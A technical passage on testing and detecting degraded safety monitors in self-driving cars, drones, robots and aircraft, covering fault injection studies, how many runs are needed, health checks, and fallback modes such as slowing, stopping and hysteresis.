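In Tempe, on G-VATL and on flight 903, a rule blocked the use of something that could have helped. Uber's car had a working emergency brake that switched off whenever the computer drove. G-VATL had an independent low-fuel signal that the warning computers ignored. Flight 903's displays had accurate data that a self-test removed. Each rule had a plausible purpose, such as preventing conflicting commands or hiding bad readings, and each caused little visible trouble until an emergency. An engineer looking for similar weaknesses should therefore check when each safeguard switches itself off or is overridden by another, as well as how it can break.

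These cases can't show how often partly disabled monitors cause accidents. Investigators rarely write long reports about degraded monitors when no hazard arose or a driver corrected the failure. The Tesla figures give nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, but calculating a crash rate would require the distance those vehicles drove with the system on in poor visibility. The crash count may also be incomplete. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes the regulator's concern that some crashes may have gone unreported.

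The trip count for Tempe is unusually good, but even with it the rate of fatal crashes is very uncertain. Taking one fatal crash in 50,000 trips at face value gives a 95% confidence interval of about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. The true rate is probably lower than the simple estimate, because investigators counted trips on this route only after somebody had died there. The 50,000 trips also include different software versions, and both cars with one operator and cars with two.

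A single accident also can't reveal the shape of a response curve, because it provides only one point. The Tempe records cover one case, with a one-second wait and an operator looking at her phone, so we can't use them to estimate how many more people such cars would hit if the wait were half a second longer, or how many fewer if operators looked away half as often.

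## Testing a degraded monitor by fault injection

Engineers can produce a whole response curve by fault injection, which means deliberately adding errors, delays or outages to a system, usually in simulation, and measuring the result.

### The procedure

Suppose that the engineers of a self-driving car want to know how badly its monitor can work before the car starts hitting broken-down vans. They would proceed as follows:

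1. Choose a fault that could really happen. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways in which monitors fail, including incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts.
2. Choose where to inject it.
3. Choose a range of severities, from zero to worse than anyone expects.
4. Run the same scenarios with a healthy monitor, with the degraded monitor at each severity, and with no monitor.
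5. Plot accidents against severity on one graph and availability on another.

There are four places to inject a fault:

| Place | Example | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The monitor receives the gap to the van as it was 0.3 seconds ago | Late camera frames |
| Logic | The trigger threshold is 2 metres instead of 10 | Bad calibration |
| Output | One "brake" verdict in ten gets lost | A faulty data link |
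| Switch | The fallback takes half a second to get control | An overloaded computer |

The switch is easy to forget. A test that only corrupted the monitor's inputs could have missed the one-second wait in Uber's software.

Running the same scenarios each time, as Terrosi and colleagues did in their paired runs, makes small effects easier to see. Suppose a healthy monitor allows 30 accidents in 3,000 scenarios and a degraded one allows 46. If each monitor was tested on a separate set of scenarios, that difference could be chance. If both were tested on the same set, and 18 scenarios ended in an accident only with the degraded monitor while two did so only with the healthy one, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

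The injector also needs checking. At zero severity, the results should match those from the healthy monitor, and when the injector discards every verdict, they should match those from running with no monitor.

Graphs of collisions and completed tasks can look very different. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a shield for robots cut the share of episodes with collisions from 66% to 27%, while the share of tasks completed stayed at about 62%. A graph of completed tasks alone would not show whether the shield was working.

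### Why the fault has to be in the monitor

Injecting faults only into the policy shows how well a healthy monitor handles a bad policy. Adding policy faults creates more hazards but doesn't degrade the monitor, so every result falls at the same point on the horizontal axis of the response curve.

In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) injected faults in the right place, corrupting the obstacle distances just before a simulated humanoid robot's safety filter used them and leaving the simulated world unchanged. They added noise in some runs and delays of up to ten steps in others, and measured collisions and task performance separately. One filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, got much worse with noise but had the fewest collisions with delay. They call these results preliminary and had time for only a few runs. Still, a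 filter that tolerates one fault may not tolerate another.

An engineer can also start with a system in which everything is degraded and repair one part at a time. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated drones flying through a gate. Each drone had a routing layer that chose its velocity and a safety filter that adjusted the velocity to avoid other drones. Both used out-of-date positions, because the drones took turns to broadcast on a shared radio channel. In a swarm of 50, 48% of the drones collided. When the researchers gave only the routing layer predictions of the other drones' current positions, 48% still collided. When they gave the predictions only to the safety filter, 1% collided. The delay therefore caused collisions almost entirely through its effect on the safety filter.

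### How DriveFI searched for dangerous faults

Early fault injectors for self-driving cars tested the whole driving system. In *AVFI* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues corrupted sensors, computing and controls, then counted completed trips and traffic violations per kilometre. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a later tool, Kayotee, could also flip individual bits in the processors and trace the resulting errors through the system.

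Most randomly injected faults do no harm. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no safety hazard in driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. About 2% of single bit flips changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, but fresh sensor data soon corrected the error. About 7% crashed or froze the software, failures that a backup system could be expected to handle.

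The group's new tool, DriveFI, looked for the moments when a fault would matter:

1. It ran each simulated drive without faults and recorded the state of the software at every camera frame. It also recorded the car's stopping margin, which the researchers call the safety potential.
2. It trained a Bayesian network, a model of how each variable depends on others, using runs with and without random faults. The links followed the structure of the driving software, for example from the planner's output to the throttle and from there to the car's speed.
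3. For each frame, it tried 41 types of fault in the network, such as setting the throttle to maximum or making an obstacle disappear. It fixed the corrupted variable at its false value and predicted the car's motion one step later.
4. It recalculated the stopping distance. If the safety potential had been positive and was now zero or negative, it listed the fault as critical.
5. It simulated only the listed faults.

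In one example, another car cuts in on a motorway and the safety potential drops from 20 metres to 2. A fault that raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a crash that braking can't prevent, though the same fault would be harmless at most other moments.

DriveFI found 561 critical faults in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of them brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or out of its lane. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Jha and colleagues estimate that simulating every fault in a single drive would take 615 days, so they put the speed-up at 3,690 times. That figure leaves out the 54 hours it took to simulate the faults DriveFI found, and including them reduces the speed-up to about 250 times.

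The contrast with random injection is also partly due to the kinds of fault injected. If the researchers had drawn 5,000 faults at random from the combinations that DriveFI searched, about eight should have caused hazards. But many of the actual random injections were bit flips in a graphics processor, which rarely affected the controls. Some faults also caused hazards without a targeted search when the researchers sustained them for 10 to 100 frames.

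DriveFI corrupted perception, planning and control, so its results don't describe a degraded monitor. Its method of selecting faults likely to cause hazards would still suit one, because a monitor fault matters only while a hazard is developing. Engineers could search for moments when the healthy monitor intervenes with little time to spare, and inject the fault then. They couldn't use the results as accident rates, because faults selected this way cause hazards unusually often (82% of the time in DriveFI). Estimating a rate requires sampling scenarios as they occur in normal driving.

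### Injecting perception errors and bad commands

Newer tools can inject the effect of a fault without simulating its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the list of vehicles that a simulated car's perception software passed to its controller as the car tried to cross a junction through traffic. In 9,661 runs, the injector could hide a vehicle, invent one, create a blind region, shift positions by an angle or a distance, or delay the information. The injector was off in another 8,695 runs.

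Hidden vehicles and blind regions were the most dangerous faults, and each raised the odds of a collision about fivefold. The odds did not differ significantly from normal when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, but they were 2.4 times as high at 10% and 8.5 times as high at 50%. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Only these two delays were tested, so the odds could rise gradually or abruptly between them.

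The distance results show why an injector needs a zero-severity check. In half of the runs with the injector on, it decided once, at the start, whether to apply an error for the whole run. Averaged over the five probabilities, it should have applied one in only about 18% of these runs. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 to 6.89. Even if the closest distance had been zero in every run with an error, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres. Something other than the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look more trustworthy, because the odds of a collision barely changed when errors were rare.

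In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty commands that directed a simulated car to skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or take a route it could not finish within its budget. Such commands can make a mission fail without bringing the car near a collision. They tested six set-ups on 108 faulty missions each, with the same traffic and fault schedules. Three monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. With those monitors, 40% to 48% of missions succeeded, compared with 44% without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised success to 73%.

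These were policy faults, and the monitors were healthy. But Tsai and Hariri also varied how many steps ahead the best monitor looked, which amounts to degrading its logic:

| Steps ahead | Missions that succeeded | Average fallback activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |

Cutting the monitor's lookahead from eight steps to four made almost no difference, but cutting it to two caused a drop of 18 percentage points. With two steps, the monitor also intervened three times as often, usually too late to save the mission.

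The fallback also limited the results. It had started in all 30 missions that failed under the best monitor, and detection was late or absent in only nine of them. Engineers should therefore record separately whether the monitor triggered in time and whether the fallback then worked, or they may blame the monitor for a weak fallback.

### Dual Stress

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor under delay, noise and missing data. A simulated one-tenth-scale car drove through crossing traffic at about 3 metres per second. Its controller repeatedly solved for the best path that kept a set distance from other vehicles.

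For each distance limit, the solver also produces a number called a multiplier, which measures how much better the plan could be if the limit were slightly looser. It is zero when the limit doesn't affect the plan and large when the car has to brake or swerve hard to meet it. The monitor adds up these multipliers over the planned path, giving later steps less weight, to get a total called dual stress. It raises an alarm when dual stress rises far enough above its level at the start of the run.

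Dual stress measures how hard it is to escape, which can differ even when distances are the same. In six pairs of test scenes, a car cut in along the same path. Stress stayed at zero when the next lane was free and rose to about 14 when another car blocked it.

The researchers compared this stress alarm with 15 detectors based on distance, closing speed and required braking. They set the thresholds on 500 training scenarios, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of harmless ones, and then ran 2,000 new scenarios. The car crashed in 309 of these, although braking could have prevented the crash for at least part of the run. The stress alarm gave timely warning of 213 of these crashes (69%), and the 15 detectors together gave timely warning of 146 (47%). Only the stress alarm warned of 85 in time, only the detectors warned of 18, and 78 had no timely warning from either.

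They then repeated all 2,000 scenarios with degraded measurements, keeping the thresholds fixed:

| Condition | Preventable crashes | Share of runs | Caught in time only by the stress alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 15% | 85 |
| 50 ms delay | 578 | 29% | 147 |
| 100 ms delay | 969 | 48% | 192 |
| Noise | 289 | 14% | 74 |
| 5% of measurements missing | 334 | 17% | 88 |
| 100 ms delay, noise and missing data | 1,066 | 53% | 181 |

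Delay did by far the most harm. Noise and missing data changed little on their own, but adding both to a 100 ms delay led to 97 more crashes. The detectors became more valuable under heavy degradation. The number of crashes that only they caught rose from 18 to 169 with the longer delay and to 308 with all three faults.

The crashes increased because the controller was also using the degraded measurements. Nothing acted on the alarms in these runs, so a worse alarm could not have caused a crash, and the rise in crashes is not the monitor's response curve. Degrading the monitor alone would be awkward with this design because the monitor gets its numbers from the controller's own calculation. Sharing that calculation means the monitor adds almost no computation, but it also exposes the monitor to common-cause failure. To test the monitor separately, engineers could give it its own copy of the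 solver, feed that copy bad data and leave the controller's data clean.

In a separate test under normal conditions, Chahine and colleagues reran the 85 crashes that only the stress alarm had caught, with the car braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them (96.5%, 95% confidence interval 90% to 99%). They acknowledge that they have not run a control arm with the same braking at moments without an alarm. Braking at some other moment might have worked just as well.

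Braking ought to have worked in nearly all 85 cases, because the researchers counted an alarm as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the calculated last moment for braking. The high success rate therefore mostly confirms that they calculated that moment correctly. The test doesn't show what would happen if the car braked at every false alarm and stopped in the path of crossing traffic.

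### Finding the threshold

Engineers can find a threshold with fewer tests by starting with widely spaced severities and adding more where the curve bends. A calculation can suggest where to look, as the delay budget does for a braking car. In the drone experiment, the safety filter had a spare margin of 0.40 metres, and drones in a swarm approached each other at 4.0 to 5.1 metres per second. At those speeds, they would use up the margin in about 80 to 100 ms.

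Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested eight values between 75 and 300 ms for the time that every drone needed to take one turn on the radio. They ran ten simulations at most settings and 30 at settings from 125 to 175 ms, where collisions began. These are the shares of drones that collided at three of the settings:

| Time for one round of broadcasts | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
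| 125 ms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

The threshold was a little higher than the calculation suggested, because information is on average only half a round old. In larger swarms, the threshold was lower and the rise after it was steeper, so a test with 25 drones would have given a dangerously optimistic limit for 100.

If a scenario replays identically, engineers can find its threshold by repeated halving. To search delays of up to one second, they first try half a second, then a quarter if the car crashed or three quarters if it didn't. Six runs narrow the range to 16 ms. This works only if a worse fault always does at least as much harm, which wasn't true of the fuel computers on G-VATL. A few extra runs at other severities can catch such cases.

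Testing faults one at a time can also give the wrong threshold. In the main drone simulations, the random error in each measured position changed every 10 ms, so it tended to average out. A real receiver would keep the same error until the next broadcast. In simulations of 100 drones, these longer-lasting errors caused no collisions without delay, and neither did a 125 ms round with the fast-changing errors. When the longer-lasting errors were combined with the 125 ms round, 48% of the drones collided, and the safe limit fell to between 75 and 100 ms.

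Testing every combination of faults is rarely practical. Ten faults, each with five severities, already give 1,125 two-fault combinations. The most useful combinations to test first are faults that use up the same margin, such as delay and position error, and faults with a common cause, such as heavy rain, which blurs the camera image and lengthens the braking distance.

### How many runs to do

A test without accidents only puts an upper limit on the accident rate. If each run independently has a probability p of an accident, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

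| Runs without an accident | Highest plausible accident rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs at each severity. If one accident happens, the engineers need about 4,750 runs to support the same claim. DriveFI's simulations of Baidu's system took nine minutes per run. At that speed, 3,000 runs at each of ten severities would take one computer 188 days. It makes sense to use perhaps 300 runs per severity for the first sweep and save the large samples for severities at which the system may have to operate.

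The drone results show that a few runs without a collision can't rule out a high collision rate. Ten such runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 26% per run, and 30 with a rate as high as 10%. Mikołajczyk and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 1.2% by pooling 250 collision-free runs, but that limit applies to the average over several swarm sizes, starting positions and delays. The collision rate could be higher in one of those settings.

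The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one scenario 3,000 times in a deterministic simulator provides only one observation. The rate applies only to the mix of scenarios tested. If every run contains a hazard, 0.1% is the accident rate per hazard, and the engineers still have to multiply it by the number of hazards per kilometre to get the rate per kilometre.

### What simulation misses

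Simulators often leave out the timing problems that degrade real monitors. Yuan and Kurdahi (*FaultGene*, 2026) therefore ran driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry and connected it to a simulated road. This setup exposes delays from a busy processor that an ordinary simulation may miss. When they dropped 1% of camera frames, the car completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres, but when they dropped 10%, it completed only 55%. When following another vehicle, it still succeeded 94% of the time with 10% of frames dropped. The experiment tested driving software rather than a monitor, but engineers could use the same equipment to drop frames before they reach a monitor.

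FaultGene also uses a language model to write the tests, which cuts the estimated preparation time from 12 hours per fault type to ten minutes. The total time for 1,000 runs and 20 fault types falls less sharply, from 440 hours to 203, because the hardware runs take as long as before. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres correctly but overestimated success in the hardest one, overtaking, at 62% instead of 55%. They are better for finding weak spots than for estimating accident rates.

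A simulator can also distort the curve beyond the threshold. In Mikołajczyk and colleagues' simulation, drones kept flying after a collision and could hit others, whereas real drones would fall. They therefore trust the simulation more for where collisions begin than for how steeply they increase. In *Dual Stress*, the other cars never changed speed to avoid a crash, though human drivers might.

### Stating the fault model

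Readers can't interpret a response curve without knowing exactly what the engineers broke. Tsai and Hariri describe each fault by its type, when it starts, how long it lasts, how severe it is and what hazard it should cause. A report on a degraded monitor should also give the place of injection and any other components that receive the fault. For the car, the description might look like this:

| Item | Example |
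|---|---|
| Fault | Constant delay in the measured gap |
| Place | The monitor's input only; the policy gets current data |
| Start and duration | From five seconds before the van appears until the run ends |
| Severity | 0 to 1 second in steps of 0.1, then steps of 0.02 near the bend |
| Expected hazard | Braking starts too late to avoid the van |
| Scenarios | 3,000 approaches sampled from fleet records, the same at every severity |
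| Comparisons | Healthy monitor, no monitor, injector on with zero delay |
| Versions | The policy, monitor and simulator used |
| End of run | The car hits something, stops or passes the van |

This description shows that the test applied a steady delay to the monitor alone. The test does not cover intermittent delays or delays that also slow the policy.

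## Detecting a degraded monitor and choosing a safer mode

A car whose monitor is slow or misses some problems can still drive safely if something detects the fault and the car slows down or stops in time. Detecting the fault is harder than responding to it, because the simplest checks only confirm that the monitor is running, and a degraded monitor usually still runs.

### Checking that the monitor is alive and on time

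The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. If the messages stop, a separate component treats the monitor as failed. A time limit on each result also detects a monitor that still works but has become slow.

*Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems* (Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino) describes a "safety kernel" for vehicles that uses both. The kernel is a small program, separate from the complex driving software. Once per cycle it checks whether any expected input is late, so the cycle length limits how quickly it can detect one. Evaluating 100 safety rules took about 6 ms on a slow processor and 0.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

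One missing heartbeat is weak evidence that a monitor has failed, because data links lose messages. The safety kernel therefore waits for a set number of failures in a row before it declares an input late, and for a set number of successes before it accepts the input again. If a monitor sends ten heartbeats a second and the link loses 1% of them at random, raising an alarm at every loss gives the car about 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring three losses in a row reduces this to about one every 28 hours, but a real failure can then go unnoticed for 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres.

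The safety kernel can fail too, so Casimiro and colleagues add a hardware observer that watches the processor's data bus. When the kernel starts a cycle, the observer starts a countdown from the cycle's deadline. If the countdown reaches zero before the kernel finishes, the observer reports a violation. It also counts incoming messages, since too many could overload the kernel. Because the observer is separate hardware, it doesn't slow the kernel down, and a software crash can't stop it.

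A heartbeat proves only that the part of the program that sends it is running. Engineers can make it more informative by having the monitor send it after completing each check. But a monitor whose trigger threshold is 2 metres when it should be 10 will still send every heartbeat on time.

### Checking that its answers are right

Engineers can find a monitor's wrong answers by giving it test inputs with known answers. For example, while the car is parked, its computer might replay recorded pictures of broken-down vans and check that the monitor orders the car to brake each time. This test would catch a bad threshold or a faulty software update but not a dirty lens, because the recorded pictures don't pass through the lens.

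A short series of tests can also miss a partial loss of detection. If a monitor starts missing 5% of hazards, it still has a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20 randomly chosen tests. With 100 tests, the chance of passing them all is 0.6%.

Comparing monitors that estimate the same quantity can reveal a fault, because if two disagree, at least one is wrong. This works during normal driving and needs no stored answers. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that a neural network steers along a taxiway. Three monitors estimate its distance from the centreline using GPS, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors, and the system uses the estimate with the highest confidence.

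Agreement between monitors is weaker evidence that they are working, because they may share an error. In Cofer's design, the vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. This keeps all three accurate while vision works, but an error in the vision estimate could spread to the others, which would then agree with it. To use agreement as a health check, an engineer would have to compare the estimates before each reset.

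A single reading can also reveal a fault if it is physically impossible. ASTM's industry standard F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives the example of a compass whose data format can hold numbers far above 360 degrees. A heading of 400 degrees is clearly invalid, but a heading of 90 degrees would pass this check even if the true heading were 80.

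A periodic self-test can check the whole chain from monitor to actuator, including rarely used parts. For example, a monitor might command a car to brake briefly at the start of each day, which tests the data link, the switch and the brakes together. Such a test misses intermittent faults and any that develop later.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A crashed or frozen monitor | Late or wrong answers |
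| Time limit | Late answers | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Known answers | Bad thresholds, faulty updates | Dirty sensors, hazards unlike the stored ones |
| Comparison | Errors in one monitor | Errors that the monitors share |
| Periodic self-test | Broken switches, links and brakes | Intermittent faults, failures since the last test |

A working monitor can still fail to protect a system, for example when rain makes a threshold set for dry roads too short. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues address this by checking whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. They list the assumptions, build a monitor for each one that estimates the probability that it holds, and combine the estimates. Suppose a proof assumes a dry road and an accurate distance sensor. If the monitors give these probabilities of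 0.9 and 0.8, and the two are independent, the proof applies with a probability of 0.72. When that probability gets too low, the system can switch to a backup controller or ask a person for help.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested this method on an underwater vehicle and on a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The combined estimates matched the true probabilities better than the individual estimates, and they predicted safety violations. The method can't detect the violation of an assumption that nobody wrote down. Ruchkin and colleagues also treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe, which is reasonable only if the response to a false alarm does no harm.

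All these checks need protection from the faults they look for. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes NASA work that gives monitors their own partition of a computer, with reserved memory and processor time. This prevents a software error in the main program from stopping the monitor, and a monitor that misses its deadline doesn't delay the main program. But both run on the same computer, so they can lose power together.

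### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose that a monitor fails completely and silently 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average, and that only a self-test every 100 hours reveals the failure. The chance of a failure between two tests is 1%. On average it happens halfway through the interval, so the monitor is then out for the remaining 50 hours. The share of time during which the monitor is silently out is therefore

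0.01 × 50/100 = 0.5%

More generally, it is about half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests, provided that the result is small.

Half a percent may seem negligible, but a monitor with a coverage of 0.99 misses only 1% of hazards when it works. The outages add almost another 0.5%, so accidents rise by about half. For a fleet whose policy creates 100 hazards per million km, the figures are:

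| Time between tests | Monitor silently out | Accidents per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.005% | 1.0 |
| 10 hours | 0.05% | 1.05 |
| 100 hours | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 4.8% | 5.8 |

More frequent tests reduce availability. If the car must park for six minutes per test, testing after every hour of driving takes up 9% of its time, and testing after every ten hours takes up 1%. The ten-hour interval seems a good compromise here, since hourly testing would prevent only about one more accident per 20 million km.

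These figures assume that the test finds every failure. If it finds 90% and the rest stay hidden until a workshop inspection every 5,000 hours, the monitor is out for 2.9% of the time even with a test every 100 hours, and the fleet has 3.9 accidents per million km. Improving the test would help much more than running it more often. Testing every hour would only lower the rate to 3.4, because nearly all the remaining outages are ones that the test can't find.

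### Continue, slow down, hand over or stop

Once the car has detected a fault, it needs a response that suits the kind of fault, which engineers can choose in advance. In the safety kernel, for example, each function has several levels of service, and a rule sets the requirements for each level. In an example from Casimiro and colleagues' paper, a vehicle may follow the one ahead closely only while the validity of its sensor data is above 70. Otherwise, it must keep a longer distance that is safe even with poorer data.

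Continuing as normal makes sense if the fault doesn't reduce protection, such as the loss of one of three interchangeable sensors. But the car can then tolerate fewer further faults, so it should probably finish the trip and not start another.

Widening the margins can compensate for small, known errors. If the measured gap may be 3 metres too long, the engineers can raise the trigger threshold by 3 metres, although the car will then brake needlessly more often. Wider margins don't help when the hazard appears too late. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres before it starts braking and another 25 while it brakes. If the van comes into view at 40 metres, no threshold can prevent the collision.

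Lowering the speed can. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the fastest the car may go:

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

With braking at 8 metres per second squared and a gap of 40 metres, the limits are:

| Total delay | Highest speed that avoids the van |
|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 18.5 m/s (67 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
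| 3.0 s | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) |

Slowing from 20 to 16 metres per second therefore doubles the delay the car can tolerate, from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, while the trip takes only 25% longer. With a delay of 1.5 seconds at 16 metres per second, however, the car stops just as it reaches the van. With its normal delay of 0.60 seconds at 20 metres per second, it had 3 metres to spare. To keep those 3 metres with a delay of 1.5 seconds, it has to slow to 15.1 metres per second.

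Slowing down makes a collision less severe, even though it can't restore a blind monitor. An impact at 16 metres per second has 36% less energy than one at 20. Slowing down can also give a noisy monitor time to recover. Cofer's aircraft has normal, slow and halt modes. In slow mode it needs less distance to stop, and the neural network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates. The aircraft therefore makes fewer needless stops on the runway, where it would be in the way of other aircraft.

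Handing over to a person takes time, during which the car must keep driving itself. When the Uber test car in Tempe alerted its operator earlier in the trip, she took control after three seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. A handover is therefore a reasonable response to a degraded monitor on a clear road, but a poor one when a van is 40 metres ahead. It is safer for the car to slow down before requesting a handover.

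Several monitors may also trigger different responses at once. Goodloe warns that responses that might be safe alone could interfere with one another, for example if one monitor triggers hard braking while another triggers a swerve. ASTM's solution is an arbitrator that always selects one source of commands. When several fallbacks are available, the monitor needs a priority order, such as lowest risk first.

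### When stopping is dangerous or impossible

A full stop is the simplest fallback, but a live traffic lane is a bad place to stop. Suppose a car's monitor fails completely 10 km from its depot. At 100 hazards per million km, driving home unprotected carries a risk of about one accident in 1,000 trips. If stopping in a fast lane leads to a collision once in 200 stops, driving home is five times safer. If the car can reach a lay-by in 500 metres, the risk of driving there is only one in 20,000, so it should stop there. These rates are invented, but they show why a car needs more than one way to stop.

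He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, propose a range of fallbacks for another taxiing aircraft. If the neural network fails, the aircraft could first navigate by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its speed and heading. This works only for a short time because errors accumulate. The last resort is to stop and contact a remote operator.

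Some systems have no safe fallback at certain moments. Casimiro and colleagues mention a planetary probe during landing, which can neither stop nor go back. If its safety kernel violates its design assumptions at that point, probably little can be done, though they add that the mission may still succeed. The crew of Apollo 11 deliberately disregarded several computer overload alarms during the first Moon landing and landed safely.

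In such systems, a degraded monitor has to be dealt with before the dangerous phase begins. The ASTM standard formalises this with two sets of conditions: those in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and those in which some fallback can keep the system safe. The designer must ensure that the system operates only where the two sets overlap. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, write that designers must close any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there.

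Engineers compute these sets at design time, but a fault can shrink them during a trip. If a car loses its radar and its camera works well only in daylight, the car has to park before dark. If a car's monitor is impaired and its only fallback is to pull over, it shouldn't enter a long tunnel without a hard shoulder.

Fallbacks need health checks as well. A monitor that detects every hazard can't stop a vehicle whose brakes have failed, and if the fallback rarely runs, the fault may go unnoticed for months. ASTM requires the fallback's output to be available at the moment of selection, but only recommends that the fallback signal the monitor when it can't provide an output.

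### Rapid switching

A system that can return to normal may switch back and forth many times. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and its fallback brakes whenever the margin is below 10 metres. Brief braking raises the margin to 10.1 metres, so the policy takes over and speeds up. At the next check the margin is 9.9 metres, and the fallback brakes again. The same can happen between a normal and a degraded mode if the monitor's delay hovers around the limit. This switching wears out the brakes, confuses drivers behind and can make the car unstable.

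One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving fallback. The car might brake below 10 metres but return control to the policy only above 15. A larger gap between the thresholds prevents more switching but keeps the car in fallback for longer.

*CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on a robot with two arms that could hit each other. Before each movement, a learned monitor estimated the risk of a collision on a scale from 0 to 1. If the risk was above 0.85, the monitor blocked the policy and a recovery routine moved the arms apart. The policy resumed only after the risk had dropped to 0.30. Between those values, if the policy wasn't blocked, the arms moved more slowly as the risk rose. At a risk of 0.5, for example, they moved at 41% of the commanded speed.

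The researchers ran each version 150 times, with 30 attempts at each of five tasks:

| Version | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed | Steps blocked | Blocked attempts that recovered and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 62% | 40% | – | – |
| Blocking only | 42% | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| Blocking and recovery | 34% | 50% | 14% | 68% |
| Full system without hysteresis | 27% | 54% | 22% | 73% |
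| Full system | 25% | 56% | 10% | 82% |

Removing hysteresis more than doubled the share of blocked steps, even though hysteresis makes the robot wait longer before it resumes. Without hysteresis, the policy probably resumed while the arms were still close together, and the monitor soon had to block it again. Collisions and completed tasks differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance in 150 attempts. The experiment therefore supports hysteresis mainly as a way to improve availability.

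The table also shows how much a monitor depends on its fallback. When the monitor could only block, fewer than a third of the blocked attempts ended in success. Adding the recovery routine more than doubled that share.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, a set period after each switch during which the controller cannot switch again. It has to be longer than the loop delay, which is the time a switch takes to show up in the readings used for the next decision. Otherwise the controller acts on readings that don't yet reflect its last switch.

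*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies this rule to a mobile network in which two software agents shared control of radio capacity. One gave more capacity to users who needed fast responses, and the other cut total capacity to save energy. Neither had information about the other, so each kept undoing the other's changes. The conflict is between two controllers rather than a policy and its monitor, but the delayed reactions are similar.

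The researchers added an arbiter that rejected a change if it broke the capacity limits, was too small to matter, or affected a setting that had changed in the last 8 seconds. They chose this waiting period, or dwell time, because they estimated the loop delay at about 7 seconds, including the 5 seconds between an agent's decisions. Their test software would start only if the dwell time was longer than the estimated delay. They argue that every accepted change then reflects all earlier changes to that setting, so the agents eventually stop making changes.

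With the arbiter, the average swing in total capacity after the initial settling period fell from 8.4 to 0.4 blocks, out of 51. But the dwell time caused only 11 of the 548 rejections (2%), and the capacity limits caused the rest. The experiment therefore shows that the arbiter steadied total capacity, but not how much the dwell time contributed. The arbiter did not help users who needed fast responses. Their delay was too long in 93% of measurements with the arbiter and 85% without it.

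A safety monitor should apply a dwell time only to the return to the policy. If it also delayed the switch to the fallback, a new hazard could arise while the car was unable to brake, much as during the one-second wait in Uber's software. The dwell time also has to allow for degradation, because a fault that lengthens the loop delay from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds would make a one-second dwell time too short. Rapid switching might then start while the monitor is impaired.

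Returning to normal operation can also require separate evidence. In Cofer's design, another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the aircraft uses the result to recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

### Voluntary standards

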